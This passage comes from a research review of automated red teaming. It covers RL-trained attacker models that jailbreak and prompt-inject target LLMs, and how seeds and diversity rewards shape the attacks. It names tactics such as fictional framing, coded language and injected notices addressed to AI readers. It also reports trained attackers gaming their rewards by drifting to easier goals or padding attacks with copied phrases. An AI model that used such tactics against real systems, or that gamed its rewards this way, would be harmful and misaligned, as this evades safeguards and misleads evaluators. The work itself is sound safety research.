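| Follows 100 seeds, ten tactics for each | 6.64 | 3.32 | 9.97 | 3.32 |
| Follows 100 seeds, one tactic for each, ten in all | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 | 3.32 |
| Follows 100 seeds, one tactic throughout | 6.64 | 0 | 6.64 | 0 |
| Ignores its seeds, pursues five goals with one tactic | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |

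(All entropies are in bits, and each attacker uses its goals and tactics equally often.)

Seeds can indirectly preserve some variety of tactics when the target has different weaknesses for different goals. If a fictional framing works best for some goals and an assumed role for others, an attacker that settles on one tactic per seed will still use both, as in the second row. If one framing works best for every goal, the attacker will use it for all of them, as in the third row, and more seeds of the same sort will only add more goals.

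The last row shows the risk of loose anchoring, where the seed appears only in the instructions and a general judge supplies the reward. Suppose the untrained model follows its seed 95 percent of the time, and attacks earn 0.3 on average when they follow the seed but 0.9 when they drift to an easier subject. The best attacker then follows its seed only 49 percent of the time at $\beta = 0.2$, and about once in 10,000 attempts at $\beta = 0.05$.

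Developers could also write the tactic into the seed. One hundred goals combined with ten tactics make 1,000 seeds and, if the attacker follows both parts, 9.97 bits. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from models that solve mathematics, science and coding problems. The researchers had another model write four different solution methods for each training problem and used each method as a fixed prefix for its own group of answers, which fairly closely resembles seeding tactics. With GRPO and the Qwen3-4B model, accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition was 43.3 percent both with and without the prefixes. It reached 56.7 percent only when the researchers added a term to the objective that held back whichever method was growing fastest.

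Fixed prefixes alone therefore did not improve that model. The result may understate how much they could help red teaming. Huang and colleagues let the model question the suggested method and removed the prefixes for the test, whereas a red team can require the tactic and keep supplying it for as long as it uses the attacker. They also measured accuracy, which is only a weak indication of how many methods a model can still use.

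### Where the narrowing begins

These calculations all concern idealized learners. In the follow-up study, Tava looked for the cause in a working system by training an attacker in three ways, or arms. In the first arm, Tava retrained the target after every second attacker update to refuse attacks that had worked. In the second, Tava left the original target unchanged. In the third, Tava retrained the target but halved the attacker's learning rate. All three arms used the same models and the same 96 requests as seeds, and rewarded only success. Each arm was one run of 24 attacker updates.

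| | Target updated | Target frozen | Target updated, half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

Tava considered six mechanisms, each at a different point in the loop, and for each one worked out what the records should look like if it were the main cause of the narrowing.

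| Possible mechanism | What the records show | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The target learns to refuse most attacks, leaving only a few kinds that work | The attacker narrowed with a frozen target too | Not necessary for narrowing |
| Some kinds of attack succeed more often to begin with | Attacks resembling earlier successes did better in every arm | Supported, but the source is unknown |
| The reward makes successful kinds more common, round after round | Successful attacks were less varied than the rest from the first round | Plausible, but not tested directly |
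| Each update uses at most 512 attacks, and the selection happens to be narrow | The selected attacks were 98 to 101 percent as varied as all valid attacks | Ruled out |
| A few very large updates push the attacker into a corner | The half-rate attacker had only small updates and still narrowed | Ruled out as the main cause |
| The measure falls for other reasons, such as longer attacks | Some of the fall remained after an adjustment for length | A partial explanation |

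The clearest result is that ADR had halved after 12 updates even when the target was frozen. This suggests that the attacker did not narrow because the target kept closing off its options, since a target that never changed should then have preserved the variety. By the end, the two full-rate arms had converged to within 0.033 of each other, and the 95 percent interval for the difference includes zero.

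It's much less certain that retraining the target delays the narrowing, although the table seems to show that it does. The two full-rate arms had identical settings until the target was first retrained, after the second attacker update. By then their ADRs already differed by 0.16 through chance alone. The frozen arm also had two very large early updates, which may have made the narrowing start sooner. Its average divergence from the starting model reached 192 and then 2,562, while nearly all other early updates stayed below 3. The updated arm's ADR, in contrast, was unusually high. Three earlier runs with an updated target had ADRs of 0.70 to 0.76 at the same point, before ending close to 0.6 in Tava's first study. Averaged over all four such runs, the gap to the frozen arm is about 0.27 instead of 0.40. One run is enough to show that an attacker can narrow against a frozen target, but not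 to measure by how many updates a changing target delays the narrowing.

The retraining was also light, at about 12 small optimization steps each time. A target that learned more from each round might force the attacker to keep switching tactics, or it might leave the attacker with fewer tactics that work. Tava's data can't show which would happen.

### A small edge that lasts

To test whether some kinds of attack work better than others, Tava found each new attack's nearest neighbor among the previous round's attacks on the same request. From the second to the twelfth round, a new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if that neighbor had succeeded than if it had failed. This gap was almost the same in all three arms and didn't shrink just after the target was retrained, so the kinds of attack that had worked before mostly kept working.

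The four-word opening that most attacks came to share had the same advantage. Late in the updated arm, attacks with that opening succeeded 62 percent of the time, while attacks with other openings, which the attacker was giving up, still succeeded 52 percent of the time.

GRPO's arithmetic explains this fairly well. If all the attacks are treated as one large group in which 85 percent share the opening, about the proportion late in that arm, the average success rate is 60.5 percent and the standard deviation is 0.49. Attacks with the opening then have an average advantage of +0.03, and the others have −0.17. In the training records, the shared opening's average advantage was near zero from the seventeenth update, while the alternatives averaged between −0.12 and −0.18 over the next few updates. At this stage, a tactic can stay dominant without a large advantage because its success rate has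 become the baseline, and training keeps making attacks that fall short of it less likely.

Lone successes may have set the direction of the narrowing early on, but they didn't sustain it. They were an earlier suspected cause because a single success in a group of 16 is reinforced most strongly. In the earlier runs, groups with a single success supplied 45 to 66 percent of all positive advantage in the first three updates and only 2 to 8 percent in the last three, yet the narrowing continued.

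Tava never measured whether an update made a given successful attack more probable, which is the most important link in the theory. That would have required scoring the same fixed texts before and after the update. The available evidence is indirect and weak. In the earlier runs, how overrepresented a family of tactics was among the successes barely predicted whether its share grew in the next round, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. In the three new arms, the correlations were higher, from 0.30 to 0.65. The records are consistent with reward leading to repetition, but other explanations might fit them too. Tava suggests changing the advantages within a group, or adding a reward for differences between attacks, and checking whether variety recovers at the same rate of success.

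The source of the edge is also unknown. The target may be weaker against hypothetical framings, the judge may count them as successes too often, or an attacker may simply get better at writing whatever it writes most. Rescoring the attacks with a second judge, or trying them on another target, would help separate these possibilities. The arms also didn't all settle on the same tactic. Hypothetical framings reached 57 to 62 percent of attacks in the updated arm, while the frozen arm alternated between those and requests to transform a text. Luck may therefore have helped determine which tactic won, as in the simulation by Lochab and colleagues.

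The distances between attacks fit the split between goals and tactics. In the untrained attacker, attacks on different requests were on average 0.021 farther apart than attacks on the same request (0.232 against 0.211). After 24 updates, this gap had hardly changed, at between 0.016 and 0.027 in the three arms, but the distance between attacks on the same request had fallen to between 0.108 and 0.151. The variety that came from the requests seems to have survived, and most of the loss was in the parts of the attack that the requests left open. But every arm used the same 96 seeds in the same way, so we can't tell from Tava's data how much narrower the attacks would have become without seeds.

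## What happened when OpenAI rewarded attacks for staying close to their seeds?

Tava's attackers read a seed before every attack, but their within-seed diversity still fell by more than a third. Their reward didn't depend on whether an attack's wording stayed near the seed. The most direct test of rewarding attacks for staying close to their seeds is the study by Beutel and colleagues, which OpenAI announced on November 21, 2024, with the preprint following in December. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), automated attackers had tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new attacks that didn't work.

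The team used seeds to make the attacks varied and reinforcement learning to make them effective. Each seed contains a goal and an example attack for the attacker, and a criterion for the judge.

### A lenient anchor

The similarity reward starts from the cosine $c$ between the embeddings of the new attack and the example, and passes it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

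$$R_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(c - 0.75)}}$$

The sigmoid's midpoint is as high as 0.75 because the team used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which gives almost any two texts a high cosine similarity. In *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user of OpenAI's developer forum reported 0.70 for a sentence about a recession and a sentence about tulips. *Calibrated Similarity for Reliable Geometric Analysis of Embedding Spaces* (Tacheny, 2026) describes this as a general fault of pretrained embeddings, whose scores fall in a narrow, high range however related the texts are. The sigmoid spreads that range out, whereas with the raw cosine as the reward, an attack unrelated to its seed would have received about 70 percent of the maximum.

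| Cosine to the example | Similarity reward |
|---|---|
| 0.70 (roughly, unrelated text) | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 1.00 (exact copy) | 0.92 |

Even so, an exact copy earns only about 2.4 times as much as an unrelated text. The team multiplies this reward by the success score, so an unrelated attack that always succeeds earns 0.38. A close rewording of the example, with a cosine of 0.95, needs a success score of at least 0.43 to earn more. If the target nearly always refuses the seed's goal, the attacker earns more by abandoning it.

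### Paying for a different second attempt

Attackers trained with this reward did well on the usual diversity measures, but the team read the attacks and found that they often relied on a few tactics. The team therefore let the attacker make several attempts at each goal in a running conversation, five in training and ten in testing. After each attempt, the attacker received a scripted message with the result and a request for a different attack. The message also included a note if the attempt was too close to an earlier one.

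From the second attempt on, the attacker earns a reward for distance from its own earlier attempts:

$$d_T = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \cos\bigl(\phi(a_t), \phi(a_T)\bigr)$$

The maximum picks out the most similar earlier attempt. If an attacker alternates between two attacks, the third attempt has a distance of zero because it copies the first. With an average, each attempt could still look fairly novel.

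OpenAI trained one version with ordinary embeddings and another with the "style" remainder described earlier, which is what is left after subtracting the directions spanned by the example attacks. The subtraction matters because the goal stays the same throughout a conversation. With ordinary embeddings, an attacker could score as novel by changing the subject, which a seed is supposed to prevent.

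Distances to the nearest of one, four or nine earlier attempts aren't directly comparable, so the team rescales them. They subtract the batch average, divide by the standard deviation plus 0.1, and apply a sigmoid with a slope of 5. Suppose the average distance is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10. An attempt at a distance of 0.30 earns 0.92, while one at 0.10 earns 0.08. This twelvefold difference comes from ordinary variation within a batch, so the pressure to move away from earlier attempts can be much stronger than the pressure to stay near the seed.

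The full reward is a product:

$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{sim}} \times R_{\text{div}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

The team multiplies the reward's factors so that the attacker can't make up for a low score on one aim with a high score on another. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity has the same sum as one that scores 0.5 on both, but their products are 0.09 and 0.25. But any factor near zero also brings the whole reward close to zero, which leaves the attacker little to learn from, so the team keeps the length factor between 0.5 and 1.

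The formula rewards similarity only on the first attempt in a conversation and diversity only on later attempts. From the second attempt on, only the judge's score can keep the attacker on its goal. In one of the two experiments, the success score was an average of two scores, so the attacker could still be rewarded while scoring poorly on one of them.

### The jailbreak test

In that experiment, the attackers tried to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo, which means getting it to produce content its safety training should block. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and started from a model without safety training, since a model with it may refuse to write attacks. A language model turned human red-teamers' attempts into 5,000 goals for training and 654 for testing. The success score was the average of two scores, one from the seed's own judge and one from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general filter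 that scores text for several categories of harm. The success rates in the table below use only the filter and count an attack as successful if any category scored above 0.5.

For comparison, the team trained a plain attacker on the filter's score and the length penalty. They also trained one with a curiosity reward, an earlier method that penalizes attacks resembling those in the last ten batches. They ran each training method three times and had every attacker make ten attempts at each test goal. The ± figures are their error bars.

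| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 | 0.69 ± 0.42 |
| Anchored | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.05 |
| Anchored, multi-step | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 | 0.86 ± 0.09 |
| Anchored, multi-step, style version | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.79 ± 0.13 |

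If unrelated texts are about 0.30 apart in this embedding model, the untrained attacker's attacks, at 0.24, were nearly as varied as unrelated texts, while the plain attacker, at 0.02, was writing almost the same thing every time. The values in the style column are higher, probably because the subtraction also removes much of what all texts have in common in this model, so the two columns shouldn't be compared.

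Plain reinforcement learning removed nearly all the diversity in the attacks. Rewarding attacks for staying close to their seeds preserved about two-fifths of the diversity that plain training lost, on either measure, and lowered the success rate by seven percentage points. The difference in diversity is several times larger than the error bars, while the difference in success is about the same size as the error bars. This is the best evidence we have that tying the reward to a seed can preserve variety in an attacker that still works.

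The multi-step reward increased diversity further. The version designed for style diversity scored 0.48 on that measure, compared with 0.31 for anchoring alone. In their NeurIPS abstract, Beutel and colleagues report "only a marginal decrease in effectiveness". That's fair for the ordinary version, whose effectiveness fell three points. The style version's fell ten, with an error bar of 13, so the true decrease could be negligible or quite large.

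The plain attacker was apparently given the seeds too, since the team prints its attacks beside the same goals and examples as the other attackers'. If so, it had the loosest kind of anchor, a seed in the instructions and a general judge, and its attacks did not follow the seed at all. It wrote an identical question about cybercrime, with a film as the pretext, for two unrelated goals, one about violence and one about stirring up quarrels.

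### What the diversity figures leave out

The team calculated diversity across all the attacks at each attempt, one per goal, then averaged the results over the ten attempts. Both columns therefore measure diversity across seeds and wouldn't show whether an attacker repeated itself across attempts on the same seed.

In the printed jailbreak samples, the anchored attacker's tenth attempt at each goal repeats its first word for word, even though it had received the scripted request for something different nine times. It also used a crime-thriller framing for both goals.

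Part of the repetition may come from running the attackers at temperature 0, where a model always outputs its most probable next word. Sampling at random, as Tava did, would presumably have produced some variation. But the multi-step attackers also ran at temperature 0 and still changed their attacks, so the setting alone can't explain the repetition.

The anchored reward makes this pattern likely. Every seed has its own example, and an attack adapted to one example earns less reward when compared with another. A single text is therefore no longer the best answer to all 654 goals, but each seed still has a single best attack.

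### Which part of the anchor did the work?

The anchored attacker had a seed-specific judge and a similarity reward, which the plain attacker lacked. The team also trained attackers with only one of these. The attacker with only the judge behaved much like the plain one, while the attacker with only the similarity reward produced substantially more diverse attacks.

They trained only one attacker for each of these combinations. Chance could easily explain the smaller differences between the ablated versions, but it is unlikely to explain the main contrast, because the error bars on overall diversity in the main experiment were between 0.01 and 0.03.

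This result leaves open whether seed-specific judges help, because the judge supplied only half the success score and the attacker could earn the other half without it. A proper test would use the seed's own judge as the only measure of success, with no similarity reward. The team's prompt injection experiment did use the judge as the only measure of success, but always added the similarity reward.

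| What decides success | With the similarity reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| General filter (jailbreaks) | Much more diverse | Nearly uniform |
| Filter averaged with the seed's judge (jailbreaks) | Much more diverse | Close to plain reinforcement learning |
| Seed's judge alone (prompt injection) | Diverse | Not tested |

Many developers would want to know about the empty case, because a seed-specific judge is easy to add and doesn't pull the attack toward a weak example.

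### Why so few attacks reached their own goal

The success rates in the jailbreak table come from the general filter. Success rates were much lower when the team instead checked whether the target had done what the seed described.

| Attacker | Success by the general filter | Success on the seed's own goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0 |
| Curiosity reward | 0.69 | 0.01 |
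| Anchored | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Anchored, multi-step (both versions) | 0.86 and 0.79 | 0.03 |

Of the anchored attacker's attacks, 89 percent set off the filter and 15 percent achieved their own goal, so at least 74 percent set off the filter without achieving their goal. A developer who had supplied 654 goals would have learned from one attempt at each that the target was vulnerable to about 98 of them.

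Beutel and colleagues attribute this to the combined success score, which averages the scores from the filter and the judge, and the arithmetic supports their explanation. An attack that ignores its goal but gets 0.95 from the filter and 0 from the judge averages 0.475, while one that pursues the goal and gets 0.3 from both averages 0.3. If the team had multiplied the two scores, the first attack would have scored 0 and the second 0.09. They note that multiplying was possible and would have changed how the attacker learned. It would also have made learning harder to start, because the untrained attacker succeeded only about once in a hundred attempts, so the product would have been near zero for almost every attack. Still, the attacker gave up on an aim at the one point where the team averaged scores.

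The target's defenses probably explain some of the shortfall. GPT-4 Turbo may have refused many of these specific requests however the attacker phrased them, and the criteria are demanding, typically requiring a detailed explanation of one particular act. But the samples suggest that the attacker often didn't generate the specific request. For the goal about violence, the anchored attacker's output was about a different crime. For the goal about quarrels, its output kept the subject but moved it into a story.

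The multi-step attackers' 0.03 is harder to explain, because they had the same judge. The most likely reason is that the similarity reward covered only one attempt in five during training and one in ten during the test. On the others, the attacker earned more by moving away from what it had already written, which it could easily do by changing the subject. The style projection is meant to remove the benefit of changing the subject, but it removes only the directions covered by the examples in the batch. In the printed samples, the style version's tenth attempts are about financial fraud and extortion, which are unrelated to either seed. Measuring success on the seed's own goal at each attempt would show whether the drift began when the similarity reward stopped.

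This may have begun sooner, with the ordinary multi-step attacker. In the same samples, it opens with the same question for both goals, a cybercrime request set in a novel, and adds a phrase copied from the seed to the end. The target is unlikely to respond to the phrase, but adding it brings the attack's embedding closer to the example's. If the cosine rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the similarity reward goes up by 46 percent. The copied phrases also make attacks for different seeds look less alike, so they may account for some of the 0.15 for overall diversity.

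An attack can therefore "follow" a seed by using similar words, by asking for the same thing, or by getting the target to deliver that thing. The similarity reward is given for similar words, in the hope that the other two will follow. In this experiment they often didn't, and the attacker's diversity across seeds rose far more than its coverage of the goals.

### Prompt injection, where the seed's judge had no rival

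The second experiment didn't have this problem. Its attacks were indirect prompt injections meant to make the model include a certain link or image, use a phrase, answer an irrelevant question or reply in an odd style. Most of these goals were harmless. A general filter can't recognize success here, because a link that is right for one user may be an intrusion for another. The success score therefore came only from the seed's own judge.

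The team used 4,664 goals for training and 1,102 for testing. They trained the attackers to plant text in web pages and tested them on text returned by software functions, so the test also required some generalization.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success on the seed's own goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Anchored | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 0.32 ± 0.10 |
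| Anchored, multi-step | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.04 |
| Anchored, multi-step, style version | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 0.35 ± 0.03 |

The success rates are lower than in the jailbreak test but much more meaningful, because in each success the target did the specific thing named in the seed. The attacker rewarded for staying close to its seeds succeeded sixteen times as often as the untrained attacker, and overall diversity hardly fell.

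The experiment can't show how much of that was due to the similarity reward and how much to the judge. An injection that asks for a particular link has to contain the link, so attacks with different goals will differ in content as long as the judge requires each attack to meet its goal. The team couldn't compare against an attacker trained without the similarity reward, because plain reinforcement learning and the curiosity reward both need a general judge.

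Style diversity, which is meant to ignore content, fell from 0.78 to 0.56, and the samples show why. The examples used several framings, such as a notice to any AI reading the page or a heading that announced instructions, but the anchored attacker turned nearly all of them into the same polite request with the goal inserted. For five of the seven goals with printed samples, the tenth attempt was identical to the first, and for the other two the main change was an added heading. The similarity reward kept the goals distinct but did not preserve the examples' framings.

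The multi-step reward's benefit is also less clear here than in the jailbreak test. Averaged over ten attempts, neither multi-step version had more overall diversity than the anchored attacker, and the ordinary multi-step version had slightly less style diversity. The team's plots show diversity rising from one attempt to the next only for the multi-step attackers. Since the averages are about equal, the multi-step attackers must have started lower. They gained a change of wording between attempts and, for the ordinary version, a success rate of 0.42.

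He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *PIPETTE* that attackers can earn embedding-distance rewards in prompt injection by rephrasing a single strategy. Samples from the style version, such as the capital-city question with a slangy cheer added, fit that description fairly well.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Beutel and colleagues report that results varied a lot between runs and depended on how they shaped the rewards. The curiosity attacker varied most, with an error bar of 0.42 around a success rate of 0.69. That would be consistent with two runs that nearly always succeeded and one that mostly failed, so its place in the table is weak evidence of how well the method works when training goes smoothly. Its success rate also fell after the first attempt, which lowers an average over ten attempts. Training was similarly unstable in the later *Training a General Purpose Automated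 Red Teaming Model* (2026), where adding a diversity reward improved some attackers but caused other runs to collapse.

The judges are a more serious worry in the jailbreak test, because the filter that helped train the attackers also graded them. The attackers converged on fictional framing, which a judge can mistake for real harm, so the 0.89 could partly reflect the filter's weaknesses. The team acknowledges the general risk and has only anecdotal evidence that narrower, seed-specific judges reduce it. If they do, the figures of 0.15 for jailbreaks and 0.32 for injections are more reliable.

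Outsiders can't easily check any of this. *CoFiBreak* (2026) lists the attacker among those without open weights, and OpenAI's target has since changed greatly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's current approach, which uses a far larger attacker that can query the target repeatedly before submitting an attack. This attacker succeeded in fewer than 4 percent of attempts against GPT-5.6 in an indirect prompt injection exercise. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with the 32 to 42 percent against GPT-4 Turbo, but an attacker that depends on one polite request would probably succeed much less often now.

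Wallace and colleagues also varied the target model. In their preliminary experiments, attackers trained against a single target often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, even though each attack had an assigned goal. Adding many targets, each robust to different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each target's weakness. In the 2024 study, every attacker faced only GPT-4 Turbo, and a framing that worked for one seed usually worked for the next.

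## Why do attackers with varied seeds still repeat one tactic?

In several later studies, every attack again started from a seed, but most of the attackers still settled on one or two tactics. The studies use different seeds, rewards and targets, so comparing them helps show what seeds can't do alone.

### Thousands of seeds, one tactic

For their system, Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues took 26,000 short requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection of synthetic prompts. Half ask for something harmful, and the other half only resemble harmful requests. The target received half of each kind unchanged, and the attacker rewrote the rest. The attacker therefore had about 13,000 seeds, compared with 96 for each of Tava's attackers.

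The attacker's instructions required it to stay on the seed's subject and to write a harmful prompt only if the seed was harmful. The reward covered much less. WildGuard, a safety classifier, labeled each rewritten prompt and each reply. The attacker received a reward when the target gave a harmful reply, answered a harmful prompt instead of refusing it, or refused a harmless one. It received a little more for keeping the seed's label and for putting its private reasoning and its attack in the right format.

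The team trained one attacker against a target that never changed and another through self-play, where a single model took both roles, so the target improved along with the attacker. The team then used GPT-4o to identify the main tactic in attacks that each attacker wrote near the end of training.

| Main tactic | Fixed target | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed story or scenario around the request | 86.3% | 27.6% |
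| Harm implied instead of stated | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| Coded language | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| All others | 6.1% | 41.3% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

The fixed-target attacker used a story or scenario in 214 of 248 attacks (86.3 percent). The self-play attacker's most common tactic, softening the wording of the request, accounted for 29.8 percent of its attacks.

The fixed-target attacker also stopped following its seeds' subjects. When the team mapped its attacks on 1,000 different seeds, the early attacks were scattered, but the later ones clustered around a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. So the attacker lost variety in its goals as well as its tactics.

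### What the label check allowed

The fixed-target attacker's faithfulness, meaning how often its prompts kept the seed's label, fell to about 60 percent. Half of the seeds were harmful, so an attacker that wrote only harmful prompts would score 50 percent. If the fixed-target attacker kept every harmful seed harmful, then it turned about four out of five harmless seeds into harmful prompts.

The reward made this worthwhile. Suppose that each part of it is worth one point, gained or lost, and leave out the part for format. For a harmless seed, the attacker's possible scores are:

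| Rewritten prompt | Target's response | Harmful reply | Refusal | Label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answers properly | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Harmless | Refuses | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Harmful | Gives a harmful answer | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Harmful | Refuses | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

If the target always answers harmless prompts, the attacker gets a reward of −1 for keeping the seed harmless. Making it harmful gives an average reward of $4p - 3$, where $p$ is the chance of success, which is higher once $p$ exceeds one half. The fixed-target attacker kept a high success rate, so the reward favored making harmless seeds harmful.

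For harmful seeds, the check didn't restrain the attacker at all, since moving to an easier harmful subject cost nothing.

The training algorithm may have made the repetition worse. Self-RedTeam uses REINFORCE++, which compares the one attack generated for each seed with attacks on other seeds in the batch, whereas GRPO compares attacks on the same seed. A success on a hard seed therefore counted for no more than a success on an easy one.

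### How much did the adapting target help?

Liu and colleagues attribute the greater variety of attacks in self-play to the target's improvement. This is plausible, because a tactic stops working once the target learns to refuse it. Against a fixed target, the same tactic can keep working throughout training.

They also ruled out extra training as the explanation. The self-play attacker in the table had also trained on ordinary conversations, unlike the fixed-target attacker, but self-play without that training still produced an effective number of 4.2. On harmless seeds alone, the gap was smaller, at 4.9 for self-play and 3.3 for the fixed-target attacker, so most of the fixed-target attacker's repetition must have come from its harmful seeds.

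But the two attackers were not equally successful. The self-play attacker's success rate declined as the target improved, and GPT-4o labeled its failed attacks as well as its successful ones. The target may have already learned to resist some of the attacker's four or five tactics. Counting tactics only in successful attacks, at similar success rates, would be more convincing.

An adapting target wasn't enough either. The team trained another self-play model without the private reasoning step, and its attacks were less diverse than any other model's, including the fixed-target attacker's. This is hard to reconcile with the team's conclusion that co-evolution, "rather than any particular training ingredient", drives the diversity. Reasoning before writing seems to have mattered at least as much, perhaps because it let the attacker consider several approaches to a seed.

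The other measures are less informative. The self-play attacks were only 17.8 percent more diverse than the fixed-target ones when measured by sentence embeddings, even though they used more than twice as many tactics. Different seeds probably made the fixed-target attacks somewhat different from each other even when they shared a tactic. Self-play attacks were also slightly more diverse than the untrained model's, at 0.866 compared with 0.832.

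The team also argues that self-play found new kinds of attack, citing the untrained model's perplexity of 24.7 on them, compared with 8.6 on other attacks. A higher perplexity means the model predicted the text less well. According to the paper's main text, the fixed-target attacker wrote those other attacks, but according to its appendix, the untrained model wrote them itself. If the appendix is right, the comparison is weak evidence, since a model usually predicts its own writing well.

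The theory behind self-play also doesn't guarantee varied attacks. The team proves that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior alone, the target responds safely to every prompt. Every attack then fails, so the attacker gets no more reward for using ten tactics than for using one. If self-play does make attacks more varied, it must do so earlier, while the target is still learning.

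*TriPlay-RL* (2026) offers some further evidence that repeated rounds of training help keep attacks varied. Its attacker had a diversity score of 0.588, which fell to 0.514 without a penalty for low diversity and to 0.156 without iterative training, in which the models presumably improve in turn. In Tava's follow-up, however, retraining the target at most delayed the narrowing.

### A strict check on the goal

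A stricter anchor can stop an attacker from wandering to an easier subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues built one into their system, AdvGRPO, which takes its seeds from AdvBench, the same list of harmful requests that Tava used. GPT-4.1 scores every attack from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the request ($f$), compliance with a prescribed strategy ($c$) and coherence ($h$). The reward for the prompt is

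$$P = \frac{f\,(c + h)}{200}$$

A faithful attack with scores of 10, 8 and 8 earns 0.80. An equally polished prompt on an easier subject that scores only 1 for faithfulness earns 0.08. A second formula scores the target's reply as its relevance to the request times the sum of its harmfulness and detail, so an irrelevant reply earns almost nothing.

Training worked well by the usual standard, attack success rate. It raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter attacker that wrote one prompt per attempt against GPT-4.1 from 23 to 79 percent on unseen AdvBench requests, and from 33 to 80 percent on HarmBench, a separate list.

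But the attacker almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. This framing recurs in the printed attacks on all three example requests, two about identity fraud and one about spreading panic with false news. The attacks followed their seeds, as the reward required. One fictional framing could satisfy both formulas for every request, and neither formula lowers the reward when an attacker reuses it.

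The prompt reward may even have encouraged some of the repetition, because it includes points for following a strategy and the team used the same strategy description throughout training.

The way AdvGRPO combines its rewards could add to this. It standardizes the prompt and reply rewards separately within each group of eight attacks, then adds them, giving the prompt reward half the weight. Suppose seven prompts earn 0.80 and the eighth earns 0.85 because the judge rated it one point higher for coherence. After standardizing, the eighth prompt scores 2.65. A single successful reply among seven complete failures would also score 2.65. With the prompt reward at half weight, one point of coherence counts half as much as a lone success, so if GPT-4.1 gives slightly higher scores to prompts styled as thriller pitches, training would push the attacker toward that style. Bullwinkel and colleagues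 did not test this. They attribute the repetition to the group-relative objective, which does not encourage alternatives.

The evidence of collapse is mostly the sampled attacks and a fall in the entropy of the attacker's word choices. Two methods for keeping word choice varied did not solve the problem. After training, the average embedding distance among eight attacks on the same request was 0.30, but the team gives no figure for the untrained attacker, so we can't tell how much variety was lost in training.

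### Three runs with a starting point

Tava tried to reproduce this narrowing and did measure the untrained attacker. Its anchor was looser than AdvGRPO's because the reward depended only on success, and the attacker's instructions suggested no tactics. The table tracks each run's ADR, which is its within-seed diversity relative to the untrained attacker's.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
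| ADR after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| First attempts that succeeded, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| After 8 updates | 42% | 4% | 35% |
| After 16 updates | 92% | 38% | 58% |
| After 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Hypothetical framings among successes, last update | 79% | 63% | 32% |

In two of the runs, diversity rose at first. Run 1 reached an ADR of 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates, while Run 2 reached 1.66 after two. The added diversity was of little use in Run 2, because the attacker still succeeded on only 4 percent of first attempts after eight updates. After the same number of updates, Run 1's attacks were slightly more varied than the untrained attacker's and about ten times as successful. Training therefore doesn't have to make an attacker's attacks less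 varied immediately, and a red team could keep an early version as well as the final one.

Over the full runs, diversity tended to fall as success rose, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. Diversity was just as strongly correlated with the number of updates, so the figures can't separate the effect of becoming successful from the effect of further training.

The final ADRs are nearly identical, but the attackers narrowed in different ways. In Run 1, 79 percent of successful attacks used a hypothetical framing, which includes fiction and thought experiments. Run 3's successful attacks were divided among hypothetical framings (32 percent), misleading context (30 percent), changes of format (19 percent) and attempts to override the target's instructions (17 percent). The effective number of tactics was about two in Run 1 and about four in Run 3. Run 1's attacker mostly repeated one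 tactic, while Run 3's attacker used several and must have lost variety mainly in how it carried out each one.

The attackers seem to have found hypothetical framings during training rather than just repeating what had worked from the start. Of the untrained attacker's 20 successes across the three runs, 13 asked for the content in another format, such as a summary or a translation, and none used a hypothetical framing. By the last three updates, hypothetical framings made up 63 percent of all successes. Twenty successes is a small sample, however.

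Tava's confidence intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because the decision to stop was made after looking at interim results that were already below the threshold of 0.75. Still, it is hard to doubt that the attacks became less spread out. At the last measurement, they were less spread out than the untrained attacker's for 22 to 24 of the 25 comparable requests in each run. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 5 percent to between 13 and 21 percent, so most attacks were still not near copies of one another.

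### Putting the tactic in the seed

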